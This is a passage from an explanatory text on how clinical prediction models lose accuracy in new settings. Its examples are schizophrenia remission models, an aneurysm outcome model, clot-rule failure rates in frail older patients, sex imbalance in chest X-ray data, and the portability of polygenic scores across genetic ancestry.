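Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, ran this experiment on five trials of antipsychotic drugs from an archive at Yale University. All five compared a drug with a placebo, recorded similar facts about each patient at the start, and rated symptoms on the same scale, the PANSS, four weeks later. The patients came from 194 sites on four continents.

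| Trial | Patients | Average symptom score at the start | In remission after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in their first episode | 321 | 103.0 | 47% |
| Chronically ill adults, trial 1 | 430 | 92.4 | 30% |
| Chronically ill adults, trial 2 | 481 | 92.9 | 32% |
| Older adults | 99 | 91.1 | 24% |
| Teenagers | 182 | 90.0 | 32% |

The models predicted remission, defined as scoring no worse than mild on eight core symptoms. They used 217 predictors, including symptom ratings, psychiatric history, blood and urine tests, and terms that let a predictor's effect differ between drug and placebo. Chekroud and colleagues fitted them with the elastic net, a form of regression that penalises large weights and can drop predictors. They tried 400 settings of the penalty and kept the one that did best in ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times.

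The researchers measured success by balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity (the share of remitting patients whom the model labels correctly) and specificity (the same share among the other patients). Plain accuracy would mislead because only 517 of the 1,513 patients went into remission, so a model that predicted remission for nobody would be right about 66% of them. That model would have a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

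| Where the model was tested | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used to build it | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within the trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| From one trial to another | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| From four trials to the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The pattern was the same under three other definitions of improvement, and with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees.

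Two thirds of the total fall in accuracy, 0.12 out of 0.18, came from overfitting and appeared before any model was tested on a new trial. Testing on another trial then removed more than half of the remaining accuracy above chance. Even the cross-validated accuracy of 0.60 is probably slightly too high, because Chekroud and colleagues chose the best penalty and measured its accuracy on the same folds.

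Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for why models trained on some trials failed on others. Schizophrenia is a broad label, so patients in different trials may have been at different stages of illness. The trials may not have collected important information, such as patients' social circumstances. Outcomes may also depend on context, such as how a trial recruited people or ran its treatment. A model trained on a single trial can't learn the effect of a circumstance that was the same for every patient in it. But large companies ran these trials to similar standards, and the researchers expect contexts to vary more between ordinary clinics.

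Differences between patients don't easily explain why the models carried over so poorly. The two trials of chronically ill adults look very similar in the table above, yet Chekroud and colleagues found little evidence that models carried over even between the most similar trials. Models beat chance in three of the six train-test pairs among the first-episode trial and the two chronic trials, and in none of the 14 pairs that involved older adults or teenagers. This is only weak evidence that models work better on similar patients. The trials of older adults and teenagers were also the smallest, so a modest success there would have been hard to detect, and the pattern did not hold consistently under the other definitions of improvement.

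The models may have had little predictive ability to carry over. A test on dissimilar people can show whether a model is general or local only if the model works for some group, and these models barely worked in the trials they were trained on.

### Whether 217 predictors were too many

The old rule of ten patients with the outcome per predictor would require 2,170 remissions for 217 predictors. The five trials had 517 in total, and the trial of older adults had 24. The elastic net's penalty is meant to compensate for such shortages, but it can do so only partly.

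Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, tested this explanation on data from the same archive. They had 18 placebo-controlled trials, including all five of the original ones, with outcomes for 4,634 patients. They repeated the experiment, but instead of holding out whole trials, they drew training and test groups of the same sizes at random from the pooled patients, so differences between trials could not cause a failure. They also cut the predictors to 33: the 30 items of the symptom scale, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or a placebo. Then they added columns of random noise to restore the original number of predictors.

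| | 33 predictors | 33 predictors plus noise | Chekroud and colleagues, new trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Random forest | 0.61 | 0.53 | – |

Useless predictors were therefore enough to reproduce the published failure, even with no difference between trials. This does not prove that useless predictors caused the failure, because all five original elastic net results also fell within the range that Hieronymus and colleagues obtained without noise, and they accept that differences between trials may have played some part.

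They then combined five methods into one model, still with 33 predictors, and tested it on each trial after training it on the others. In 16 of the 18 trials, the accuracy was within the range expected for a random group of patients of that size. Testing on a new trial therefore caused little detectable loss of accuracy, though that range was wide because most of the trials had only 100 to 470 patients with outcomes.

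The best result came from three further trials without a placebo group, which had played no part in building or tuning the model. Balanced accuracy among their 1,508 patients was 0.68, compared with 0.63 for patients held out from the original 18 placebo-controlled trials. This is also the cleanest test in the study, because Hieronymus and colleagues had tuned their methods on all 18 original trials and had chosen the 33 predictors partly because they looked promising in earlier analyses. The three trials differ systematically from the rest, though, with fewer patients dropping out and slightly more going into remission.

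It is unclear how the models reach 0.68. They may be detecting little more than which patients start just above the remission limit and so need to improve only slightly to cross it. Hieronymus and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and call the models' accuracy far from clinically useful.

Hieronymus and colleagues counted a patient as a predicted remission if the estimated risk was above 50%. Balanced accuracy can be low at that cut-off even when a model ranks patients reasonably well. For example, suppose a model's estimated risks are all correct, its C-statistic is 0.61, and 35% of patients in the trial remit. If the linear predictor is normally distributed in each outcome group, the model's balanced accuracy is 0.58 at the best cut-off but only 0.52 at 50%, because it hardly ever gives anyone a risk that high. Hieronymus and colleagues note that a better cut-off might have improved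 their results. A balanced accuracy near 0.5 is therefore weaker evidence that a model is useless than a C-statistic near 0.5.

### A model for ruptured brain aneurysms

If moving from one trial to another were enough to ruin a model, we would expect models for other diseases to fail too. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (de Winkel, Maas and colleagues, 2024) used data from 11,931 people who had bled into the space around the brain after an aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery, burst. The data came from 14 sources, including randomised trials and hospital registries, spread over four continents and 30 years. The model estimates the risk of death or serious disability at least three months later from six characteristics: age, the patient's condition on arrival, high blood pressure, the size and position of the aneurysm, and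 the amount of blood on the brain scan.

For each study, they built the model on the other 13 and tested it on that study. They also fitted a membership model, which predicts which sample a patient came from. Its C-statistic was at least 0.70 in 12 of the 14 studies and at least 0.80 in five, so most of the test groups were clearly unlike the patients used to build the model. The table lists nine of the studies, with the least similar first.

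| Study left out | Patients | Membership model's C-statistic | Aneurysm model's C-statistic | Model-based C-statistic | Correction needed to the linear predictor | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHU | 60 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.71 | −1.40 | 1.17 |
| Chicago | 75 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.77 | +0.75 | 0.82 |
| Tirilazad | 3,552 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.77 | −0.38 | 0.91 |
| IMASH | 327 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.78 | +0.42 | 0.10 |
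| SHOP | 1,500 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 | +0.47 | 1.31 |
| Utrecht | 433 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | −1.03 | 0.89 |
| ISAT | 2,143 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Leeds | 117 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| MASH 1 and 2 | 1,484 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | +0.25 | 0.99 |

The model ranked patients almost as well in the left-out studies, where the C-statistic averaged 0.74, as in internal validation, where it was 0.77. The C-statistic was between 0.73 and 0.78 in the five least similar studies, while Leeds, one of the two most similar, had one of the lowest values. Similarity therefore seemed to be a poor guide to how well the model would rank patients.

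Calibration was much less stable. On average it looked excellent, with a slope of 0.96 and almost no correction needed, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled, so a hospital could not tell from the average how large its own errors might be. Patients in the HHU trial with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 20%. For patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the actual risk was about 8% in Utrecht and about 35% in Chicago.

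Case mix does not seem to explain the poor rankings in IMASH and Leeds, two of the three weakest, although De Winkel and colleagues attribute them to it. The model-based C-statistic was still 0.78 in IMASH and 0.76 in Leeds, so a correct model would have ranked these patients well. The loss must come from predictors that related differently to the outcome, or from the data. IMASH recorded neither the size nor the position of the aneurysm, and the researchers filled in both with estimates based on the pooled records. Even so, its slope of 0.10 means that age and condition on arrival were almost useless for predicting recovery, which would be strange in any group of such patients. Leeds had only 117 patients, and its C-statistic could plausibly have been between 0.52 and 0.79.

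ISAT is the real example of case mix, since the observed and model-based values fell together. The trial excluded about 90% of the patients screened and kept those with a good outlook and aneurysms in particular places.

The whole experiment is also limited because several studies had no data on one or more of the six characteristics. De Winkel and colleagues warn that filling these gaps with estimates based on all the studies together may have made the studies look more alike than they were and the model look better than it is.

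The aneurysm model probably transferred better to new trials than the schizophrenia models because it had more outcome data and stronger predictors. It had over 2,200 bad outcomes for six predictors, and some of those predictors, such as whether a patient arrives in a coma, are strongly related to the outcome. When predictors are that strong, differences between studies make the predicted risks inaccurate before they disrupt the ranking of patients by risk.

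### The choice of outcome

Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, also studied schizophrenia, using two trials chosen because their patients differed. One enrolled Americans with established illness, average age 41, and the other enrolled Europeans in their first episode, average age 26. The researchers built a model in each trial from 91 predictors that both had recorded, then tested it in the other. They repeated this for several definitions of outcome at three months. Two of them had also worked on the *Science* paper by Chekroud and colleagues.

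| Outcome (and measure) | Established illness, cross-validation | Same model, first-episode patients | First episode, cross-validation | Same model, established illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remission (balanced accuracy) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Total symptom score (correlation) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Percentage change in symptoms (correlation) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

A fourth outcome, a drop of at least 25% in symptoms, was hard to predict within either trial, and neither trial's model predicted it in the other trial.

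Models of remission transferred in both directions between groups that differed far more than the chronic trials in the earlier experiment. But the outcomes that transferred best depend heavily on how ill a patient already is. Someone with a high symptom score today will probably have a fairly high one in three months, whatever the treatment does. Outcomes that measure change, which are closer to what a psychiatrist choosing a drug wants to know, were barely predictable in any group. Coutts and colleagues checked whether their models relied on current severity, and found that their model of the total score did much better among established patients whose symptoms hardly changed. The remission model's performance differed less between patients who changed and those who did not, so they think it detects something beyond current severity.

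The models' risk estimates did not transfer as well as their balanced accuracy. About 68% of first-episode patients were in remission after three months, compared with 31% of those with established illness. The model built on established patients therefore overestimated the risk of continuing illness among first-episode patients, and the model built on first-episode patients underestimated it among established patients. Coutts and colleagues conclude that doctors would need to recalibrate the models locally, and that neither is ready for clinical use.

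In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) predicted depression severity and contrasted their results with the failure that Chekroud and colleagues had reported. They also used the elastic net, trained on 366 hospital patients who had joined research studies in Münster, Germany. They then rebuilt the model using only the five most useful of 76 predictors: two personality traits, general functioning, physical complaints and emotional abuse in childhood. Across nine other samples, including outpatients and members of the general public, the correlation between predicted and actual severity was 0.60. It ranged from 0.73 among routine patients at the same hospital to 0.48 in the general population, where only two of the five predictors were available.

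Richter and colleagues describe a correlation of 0.60 as an accuracy of 80%. The 80% is the correlation rescaled (50% plus half of 60%), not the share of patients the model classified correctly.

More importantly, the model estimates how depressed people are when they answer the questions, which is easier than forecasting who will recover, so the two studies do not really contradict each other. When Richter and colleagues applied the model to severity after treatment, the correlation fell to 0.50 overall and to 0.20 in an outpatient group treated for about 20 months on average. They also tried to identify people who stayed severely depressed despite treatment, leaving out one site at a time. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.86, but only 91 patients had that outcome.

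### Larger and more varied training data

Pooling trials was supposed to make models less dependent on the context of any one trial. For Chekroud and colleagues it made no difference, with a balanced accuracy of 0.54 for models trained on one trial and on four. Hieronymus and colleagues increased the training group more than elevenfold, from 384 patients to 4,384, but balanced accuracy rose only from 0.60 to 0.63 in held-out patients and from 0.63 to 0.68 in the three unseen trials. Removing the noise predictors from the random forest produced a larger gain without additional patients.

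Their experiment changed the number of patients but not how varied they were, because even the groups of 384 came from a mixture of 18 trials. It can't show what variety alone would add. The best evidence on that is still Pike's intensive care study, where models trained on many hospitals transferred better at the same sample size.

Models usually lose only a little accuracy when tested on a new site within the same study. *Individualized prediction of three- and six-year outcomes of psychosis* reports balanced accuracies of 0.62 to 0.68 in cross-validation and 0.60 to 0.65 when a whole site was left out of training. In a depression example from *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, the typical prediction error was 5.31 to 5.40 under a random split and 5.49 to 5.60 when the test patients came from a different region. The choice of split affected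 the error more than the modelling method did. Sites within a study share a protocol, so the loss is probably larger between separate studies.

More patients would help if the useful predictors were weak and numerous. Hieronymus and colleagues simulated this with 50 informative predictors, 450 useless ones and 1,600 training patients. The elastic net reached 93% of the best possible balanced accuracy when each informative predictor had a correlation of 0.15 with the outcome, but only 41% when the correlation was 0.05. They reason that standard trial records probably contain no strong predictors of recovery from schizophrenia, because such predictors are easy to find even in small samples and somebody would have found them by now.

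Researchers disagree about what data to collect instead. In PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), Chekroud doubts that genetic tests and brain scans could be gathered from enough patients. Chekroud also compares small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, the earliest tests in people, after which many drugs fail. Joshua Gordon, then the departing director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, wants to add cheap computer tasks that measure how a patient perceives things or responds to rewards.

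## Experiments across sex, age and genetic ancestry

Two clinical trials usually differ in many ways, so when a model built on one fails on the other, it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. In other experiments, researchers narrow this down by changing one characteristic of the training sample while keeping the rest as constant as they can, or by testing one trained model on a series of groups that differ gradually.

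### Men and women in chest X-ray data

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest diseases and varied the share of women in the training data. The images came from a public collection of 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, and 43.5% of the X-rays showed women. Each training set had 48,568 images, and 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them showed women. The researchers gave both sexes the same number of cases of each disease so that only the mix of sexes varied. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and measured the C-statistic separately in men and women.

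Networks trained only on men did worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. When one sex made up a quarter of the training images, the average C-statistic for that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced training set. With a balanced set, it did not differ significantly from the result of training on that sex alone. The pattern was the same with two other network designs and in a second collection of 224,316 X-rays.

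Networks trained on the balanced set did about as well on women as those trained on the all-female set, although the balanced set had only half as many X-rays of women, about 24,300. Either the other 24,300 images of women would have added little, or images of men were an adequate substitute. Either way, a developer does not need a separate model for each sex, but does need more than a token number of images of each.

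Later experiments found that the effect depends on the disease and on how the imbalance arises. In 2022, *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* repeated the design for covid-19, with 11 mixtures from all women to all men in steps of 10%. Sex made a slight difference in two of the three diagnostic tasks, too small to matter much in practice. Training on a single age band had a more consistent but also small effect. The researchers varied the mix of sexes among the patients with covid-19, so the networks may have been trained on comparison images of both sexes, which would have reduced the imbalance.

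A balanced training sample does not guarantee equal accuracy either. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023) describes a network trained on brain scans from 432 people, balanced by age and sex. Its balanced accuracy was about 88% in women and 79% in men, although the patients' clinical scores did not indicate that the women were more severely ill. The men's scans may have been harder to classify.

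A 2025 experiment, *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, varied how common the disease was in each sex rather than the number of men and women. The researchers trained networks to detect narrowed leg arteries from images of the calf made with laser light and ultrasound. In one training set the disease was equally common in both sexes. In the others it was two or five times as common in men, or all the patients with the disease were men. A network could also predict a person's sex from the calf images, with a C-statistic of 0.75. When most of the diseased legs in the training data belong to men, signs of a male calf help predict disease there, but not in a group where women are equally affected. The networks trained on unbalanced data lost up to 0.21 in C-statistic on balanced test data, and their errors shifted further towards missed disease in women as the imbalance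 grew. The test pool had only 40 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But training data with equal numbers of women and men can still produce this bias if the disease is more common in one sex.

### Children and models built in adults

Testing an adult model in children is a form of domain validation. The model is likely to perform worse in children because a resting heart rate that would be worrying in an adult is normal in a toddler, and children are hospitalized for different illnesses. In the schizophrenia experiments by Chekroud and colleagues, no model transferred to or from the trial of teenagers.

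In *Self-supervised machine learning using adult inpatient data produces effective models* (2023), Lemmon and colleagues found a case in which training on adults improved predictions for children. Because hospitals have too few records of children to train large models, the researchers trained a model on the electronic records of adult inpatients. They used self-supervised learning, in which the model learns to predict parts of the records from other parts and needs no outcome labels at that stage. When tested on children, the model had an average C-statistic of 0.902 across 11 outcomes, compared with 0.868 for ordinary logistic regression models trained on children.

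The more sophisticated method also had the larger data set, so the comparison does not show that adult records are better than children's records for predicting what happens to children. A fairer test of the effect of age would train the same kind of model on equal numbers of adults and children. The result does show that much of what such a model learns from adult records, such as which diagnoses, drugs and tests tend to occur together, is also useful for children. However, all the patients were treated within one records system, and these systems often differ between hospitals. The figures also cover only ranking, not calibration.

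Developers can also train a model on adults and children together. Sabharwal, Hurst and colleagues (*Combining adult with pediatric patient data*, 2022) predicted which patients would need intensive care or a ventilator after planned surgery at an academic hospital that treats both age groups. The risk factors differed between adults and children. Machine learning methods were equally accurate in children whether trained on children's records alone or on the combined records, but regression did better with children's records alone.

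Plain regression probably predicts poorly for underrepresented groups because it has only one weight for each predictor. Suppose a predictor's correct weight is 1.0 in adults and 0.2 in children, and 90% of the records belong to adults. The combined weight will be roughly 0.9, which is nearly right for adults and badly wrong for children. A more flexible method can let a predictor's effect depend on age. In intensive care, however, flexible models transferred less well than simple ones to hospitals that had contributed no data, so flexibility seems to help when the training sample includes the unusual group and to hurt when it doesn't.

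Researchers have since applied self-supervised learning to continuous heart rate and blood pressure recordings from intensive care units. How well those models carry over from one group of patients to another is still poorly understood, especially for children.

### Frail older people with a suspected clot

The Wells rules are two checklists for suspected clots, one for deep vein thrombosis and one for pulmonary embolism. If a patient scores low and has a normal D-dimer test, the doctor can rule out a clot without a scan. The failure rate of this strategy is the share of cleared patients who turn out to have a clot, and its efficiency is the share of all patients who are cleared. Specialists generally accept a failure rate of 1% to 2%, partly because about 1.2% of patients have a clot within three months even after a normal CT scan.

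Schouten, Geersing and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of the Wells clinical prediction rule for pulmonary embolism*, tested the Wells rule for lung clots in people aged 60 and over, many of them in nursing homes. A companion study, *Validation of the Oudega diagnostic decision rule for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis* (2015), looked at an even frailer group. It tested the points score that Dutch general practitioners use for leg clots, which was developed with younger primary care patients.

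| | Wells rule, clots in the lungs | Oudega rule, clots in the leg |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 294 | 348 |
| Average age | 76 | 81 |
| Living in a nursing home | 44% | 85% |
| Had a clot | 28% | 47% |
| Cleared by the rule and a normal D-dimer | 85 (29%) | 69 (20%) |
| Cleared patients who had a clot | 5 (5.9%) | 4 (5.8%) |
| Share of all clots that the strategy caught | 94% | 98% |

Both failure rates were about three times the accepted limit, although with so few missed clots the true rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. Both strategies caught nearly all the clots, and their failure rates were high mainly because clots were so common. A positive infection test was more likely to be correct in van Amsterdam's HIV clinic for the same reason. In a general practice where 9% of patients with suspected embolism have it, the Wells strategy would have a failure rate of about 1.5% if it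 caught the same 94% of clots and cleared the same 38% of patients without one. By the same reasoning, the Oudega strategy would have a failure rate of about 1.9% among patients like those in the thrombosis model's development sample, 22% of whom had a clot.

A much larger study shows that settings differ in more than the frequency of clots. In *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, Geersing, Takada and colleagues (2022) pooled the records of 35,248 patients from 23 studies and sorted them into four settings. They could evaluate the Wells rule with the usual D-dimer limit of 500 nanograms per millilitre in three of these settings.

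| Setting | Median age | Had an embolism | Median D-dimer in patients without an embolism | Embolisms caught | Patients without an embolism whom the strategy cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 51 | 9% | 440 | 99% | 41% |
| Referred to hospital by a doctor | 57 | 20% | 606 | 99% | 35% |
| Already in hospital or a nursing home | 60 | 24% | 1,000 | 99% | 20% |

The strategy caught nearly the same share of embolisms in each setting, but it became much less useful from one setting to the next because illness and age raise the D-dimer in people who have no clot. In hospitals and nursing homes, half of the patients without an embolism had D-dimer levels at least twice the limit. Van Amsterdam expects diagnostic models to keep their discrimination, but this assumes that people without the disease are otherwise the same everywhere, which was not true here.

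Failure rates also rose with the frequency of embolism. Another checklist, PERC, uses no blood test and is meant for patients whom doctors already consider unlikely to have an embolism. Combined with a low Wells score, it had a failure rate of 1.1% among people who had gone to an emergency department on their own initiative, 7% of whom had an embolism. Among patients referred to hospital by a doctor, the failure rate was 6.0%, although PERC caught a slightly larger share of the embolisms in that group. For patients already in hospital or a nursing home, the various strategies had failure rates of 1.7% to 5.1%, and Geersing and colleagues considered none of them safe enough by a standard that allows for how common embolism is. That group had only 2,410 patients, however, and the estimates were imprecise.

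The best evidence on the Wells rule for leg clots is *Exclusion of deep vein thrombosis using the Wells rule* (2014), a pooled analysis of 10,002 outpatients from 13 studies. Patients with a low score and a negative D-dimer test had a 1.2% chance of a clot, and the result was similar for men and women and for primary and hospital care. Cancer made a bigger difference: at any given score, a clot was almost twice as likely in patients with cancer as in those without it. A previous clot raised the likelihood by a similar amount. The combination of score and test could rule out a clot in only 9% of cancer patients, compared with 29% of all patients. Checking the rule only by sex and care setting would have missed the group in which it worked least well.

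D-dimer rises with age, so one remedy is to set the limit at ten times the patient's age from the age of 50, or 800 for someone aged 80. *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer Cutoff Levels to Rule Out Deep Vein Thrombosis* (2026) reports a test of this limit on 3,205 emergency department patients in four countries. Among the 379 patients aged 75 or over whose Wells score did not indicate a high risk, the higher limit increased the number with a negative D-dimer from 33 to 99, and none of the 99 turned out to have a clot. With 99 patients, a true failure rate of up to about 4% is plausible.

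These patients were nearly as old as those in the Dutch nursing homes, but they had come to an emergency department as outpatients, and only 14% of the whole study group had a clot, compared with 47% in the Oudega study. Because the failure rate depends on how common clots are, the new limit still needs to be tested in nursing homes.

### People who do not fit a sample's typical profile

A model can also fail for people who were in its development sample. Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, looked for such people. They trained models to predict people's scores on a range of cognitive tests, such as memory tests, from functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. They deliberately recruited a varied group, including people with psychiatric illnesses, and repeated the analysis in two public data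 sets. In each case, they tested the models on people not used for training and examined whose scores the models predicted wrongly.

The models tended to misclassify the same people repeatedly on the same kind of test, and the pattern carried over to the other data sets. The models reflected a whole profile in which test scores were linked to social background and clinical symptoms, rather than memory or any other single ability. If most high scorers in a sample have had long schooling and few symptoms, a model can do well by recognising the brain patterns that go with those traits. It will then tend to underrate a high scorer who left school early.

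Average accuracy hides this kind of failure. In an invented example, 80% of people fit the profile, and the model classifies 70% of them correctly but only 30% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 62%, which looks modest but useful, even though the model does much worse than a coin toss for one person in five. Cross-validation would give about 62% each time, because each held-out group contains the same mixture of people. A membership model would not help either, because it cannot distinguish two samples with the same share of people who don't fit the profile.

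Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *Brain-phenotype predictions can survive across diverse real-world data*. They trained models on one of three American studies of children and young people, with 1,291, 1,110 and 428 participants, and tested them on the others. The predictions still generalized, although the studies differed in age range, ethnic make-up, symptoms, scanning methods and cognitive tests. For two of the studies, the best predictions came from models trained on a different study.

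The two findings are compatible. Greene and colleagues also found that their models' errors carried over between data sets, and a profile that links schooling, symptoms and test scores probably holds in much of American society. A model that relies on this profile could therefore pass a test in another American study and still fail for the same kind of person in both. To check for this, researchers need to report accuracy separately for people who fit the profile and people who don't, instead of giving a single figure for each study.

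### Polygenic scores and genetic distance

Sex and age group come in a few categories, but genetic ancestry varies continuously, and researchers can measure how far each person is from a training sample. Much of the evidence comes from polygenic scores, which estimate a person's inherited tendency towards a trait such as height or diabetes by adding up many small genetic effects:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

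Each x is the number of copies of a genetic variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each w is the change in the trait associated with one copy. If three variants have weights of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 cm and someone carries 2, 1 and 0 copies, the variants add 0.5 cm to that person's predicted height. Real scores may use many thousands of variants. The weights come from genome-wide association studies, which compare the variants and traits of very large numbers of people, most of them of European ancestry.

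Scores would lose accuracy in other ancestries even if biology worked identically in everyone, for at least two reasons. One is that many variants in a score do not affect the trait themselves but lie near a variant that does, and people usually inherit the two together. The strength of this link varies between populations, so a good marker in one population can be a poor one in another.

The second reason is that a variant's frequency differs between populations. A variant with weight w that makes up a share p of the copies at its site in a population contributes 2p(1 − p)w² to the variance in scores. That is 0.5w² when p is 50% and 0.095w² when p is 5%, less than a fifth as much. The weight may still be correct, but the variant distinguishes fewer people, much as in a sample with a narrower case mix.

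Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, estimated that these two differences account for 70% to 80% of the loss in people of African ancestry for traits like body mass index and type 2 diabetes. A 2025 study of 52 traits, *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, put the figure at 82% for African ancestry, but only 34% for East Asian and 25% for South Asian ancestry. The rest of the loss must have other causes, such as variants whose effects differ between populations or environments. Scores built on data from Europeans kept about 24% of their predictive power among people of African ancestry, 37% among people of East Asian ancestry and 51% among people of South Asian ancestry.

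Averages for such broad groups treat everyone in a group alike. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, estimated accuracy person by person instead. They built scores for 84 traits from 371,018 people in UK Biobank labelled as white British, and applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. To measure a patient's genetic distance from the training sample, they summarised everyone's DNA in 20 numbers that capture the main patterns of genetic variation, and took the distance between the patient and the centre of the training sample. They defined the accuracy for each person as

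accuracy = 1 − (remaining uncertainty about the person's genetic value / variance of genetic values)

If the genetic values have a variance of 0.25 and the remaining uncertainty for one patient is 0.10, the accuracy for that patient is 0.6.

Accuracy fell steadily with genetic distance from the training sample, with an average correlation of −0.95 across the 84 traits and no sharp change at the edge of any ancestry group. Among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. For height, average accuracy was 0.71 in both the closest tenth of Hispanic patients and the most distant tenth of European ones. The method also estimates accuracy for the 6% of patients whom the usual software could not assign to any ancestry group.

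The correlation of −0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because Ding and colleagues calculated both accuracy and distance from people's DNA, and under their simplest assumptions the accuracy formula is almost a restatement of distance. As a better check, they sorted the patients into 20 bands by distance and compared the height scores with the patients' measured heights. Accuracy still fell almost linearly with distance across the bands, with a correlation of −0.92.

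They also describe their accuracy figures as upper bounds, since the method assumes that each variant has the same effect in everybody. The method can fail, as it did for neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. One variant that is common in people of African ancestry strongly lowers the neutrophil count, but it is so rare in white British people that the training data did not include it. African American patients therefore had higher scores than average, although their actual counts tend to be lower. A larger white British sample would hardly help, because few people in it would carry the variant.

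### Differences within one ancestry

People who match a training sample in ancestry may differ from it in other ways. Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020), in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, examined people in UK Biobank who shared the same broad ancestry. The accuracy of the scores depended on people's sex, age and socioeconomic status, for traits including blood pressure, body mass index and years of schooling. Differences in marker variants and variant frequencies within such a group are negligible, so they can't explain much of this variation. Accuracy also depended on the design of the study that supplied the weights. Testing a score in people of the right ancestry can therefore still give a misleading estimate of its accuracy if they differ in other ways from the people it will be used for.

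Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, then compared how well genetic distance and neighbourhood deprivation explained prediction error. They built scores for 15 traits from 336,923 white British participants in UK Biobank and applied them to 69,500 other participants. They measured how far each prediction was from the person's actual trait, whereas Ding and colleagues had estimated uncertainty from DNA. For height, genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in squared error between individuals. An index of neighbourhood deprivation also explained little, between 0.02% and 0.53% depending on the trait, but more than genetic distance did for most traits. For 11 of the 15 traits, the average error rose steadily with deprivation.

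The figure of 0.51% is compatible with the findings of Ding and colleagues. Suppose a score explains 20% of the variation in a trait for the half of people who are close to the training sample, and only 5% for the half who are far from it. The average squared error, as a share of the trait's variance, is then 0.80 in the near group and 0.95 in the far group. But individual errors vary widely by chance in both groups. If they are normally distributed, knowing which group a person belongs to explains only about 0.4% of the variation in squared error, even though the score's predictive power is three quarters lower in the far group.

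A tiny percentage is expected even where distance matters a great deal to a whole group, but it means distance is nearly useless for predicting how wrong a particular patient's score will be. The comparison with deprivation is more informative because both percentages are on the same scale. However, the errors may grow with deprivation partly because the traits themselves vary more among poorer people, not only because the scores work less well for them.

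Wang, Lin and colleagues used 250 narrow bands of genetic distance and found that accuracy changed with distance differently for different traits. For height, it fell almost steadily. For weight and body fat, it peaked at intermediate distances. For white blood cell counts, it fell nearly to zero among people only a short distance from the training sample. Comparing only a near and a far group would have shown a loss for both height and white blood cell counts, but not the difference in how accuracy fell. When the researchers re-estimated the effects of the variants in the score for lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, 31.7% of them pointed in the opposite direction in the nearby group, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a type of blood fat. They suspect that genes for immunity change quickly under pressure from local infections, so the same genetic distance matters more for immune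 traits than for others.

Other recent work confirms that the rate of decline varies between scores. In *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026), scores built on Europeans kept on average only 3.8% of their predictive power in Americans of African ancestry, far below the 24% in the study of 52 traits. *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* (2026) found a large loss for height but almost none for one type of cholesterol in people of South Asian ancestry. Cholesterol depends on fewer variants than height, so there are fewer markers that could be wrong.

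Accuracy can be just as uneven within a single ancestry label. "African ancestry" covers more genetic variation than any other such label, and *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* (2023) found that accuracy differed as much between populations from different parts of Africa as between continental groups outside it. A score that works well in one African population may therefore not work in another.

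Whether a score seems to work better or worse with distance can depend on the measure. For type 2 diabetes, Wang, Lin and colleagues labelled people as likely cases if their score was in the top quarter of the range for white British participants. Precision, the share of those labelled who had diabetes, stayed roughly constant at medium and large distances, while recall (sensitivity) generally rose. Someone screening for as many cases as possible would conclude that the score worked better in distant groups. Recall may have risen partly because the cut-off was fixed. If average scores rise with distance, the same cut-off labels more people, whether or not the score distinguishes cases from non-cases any better.

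## Prediction tools observed in routine care

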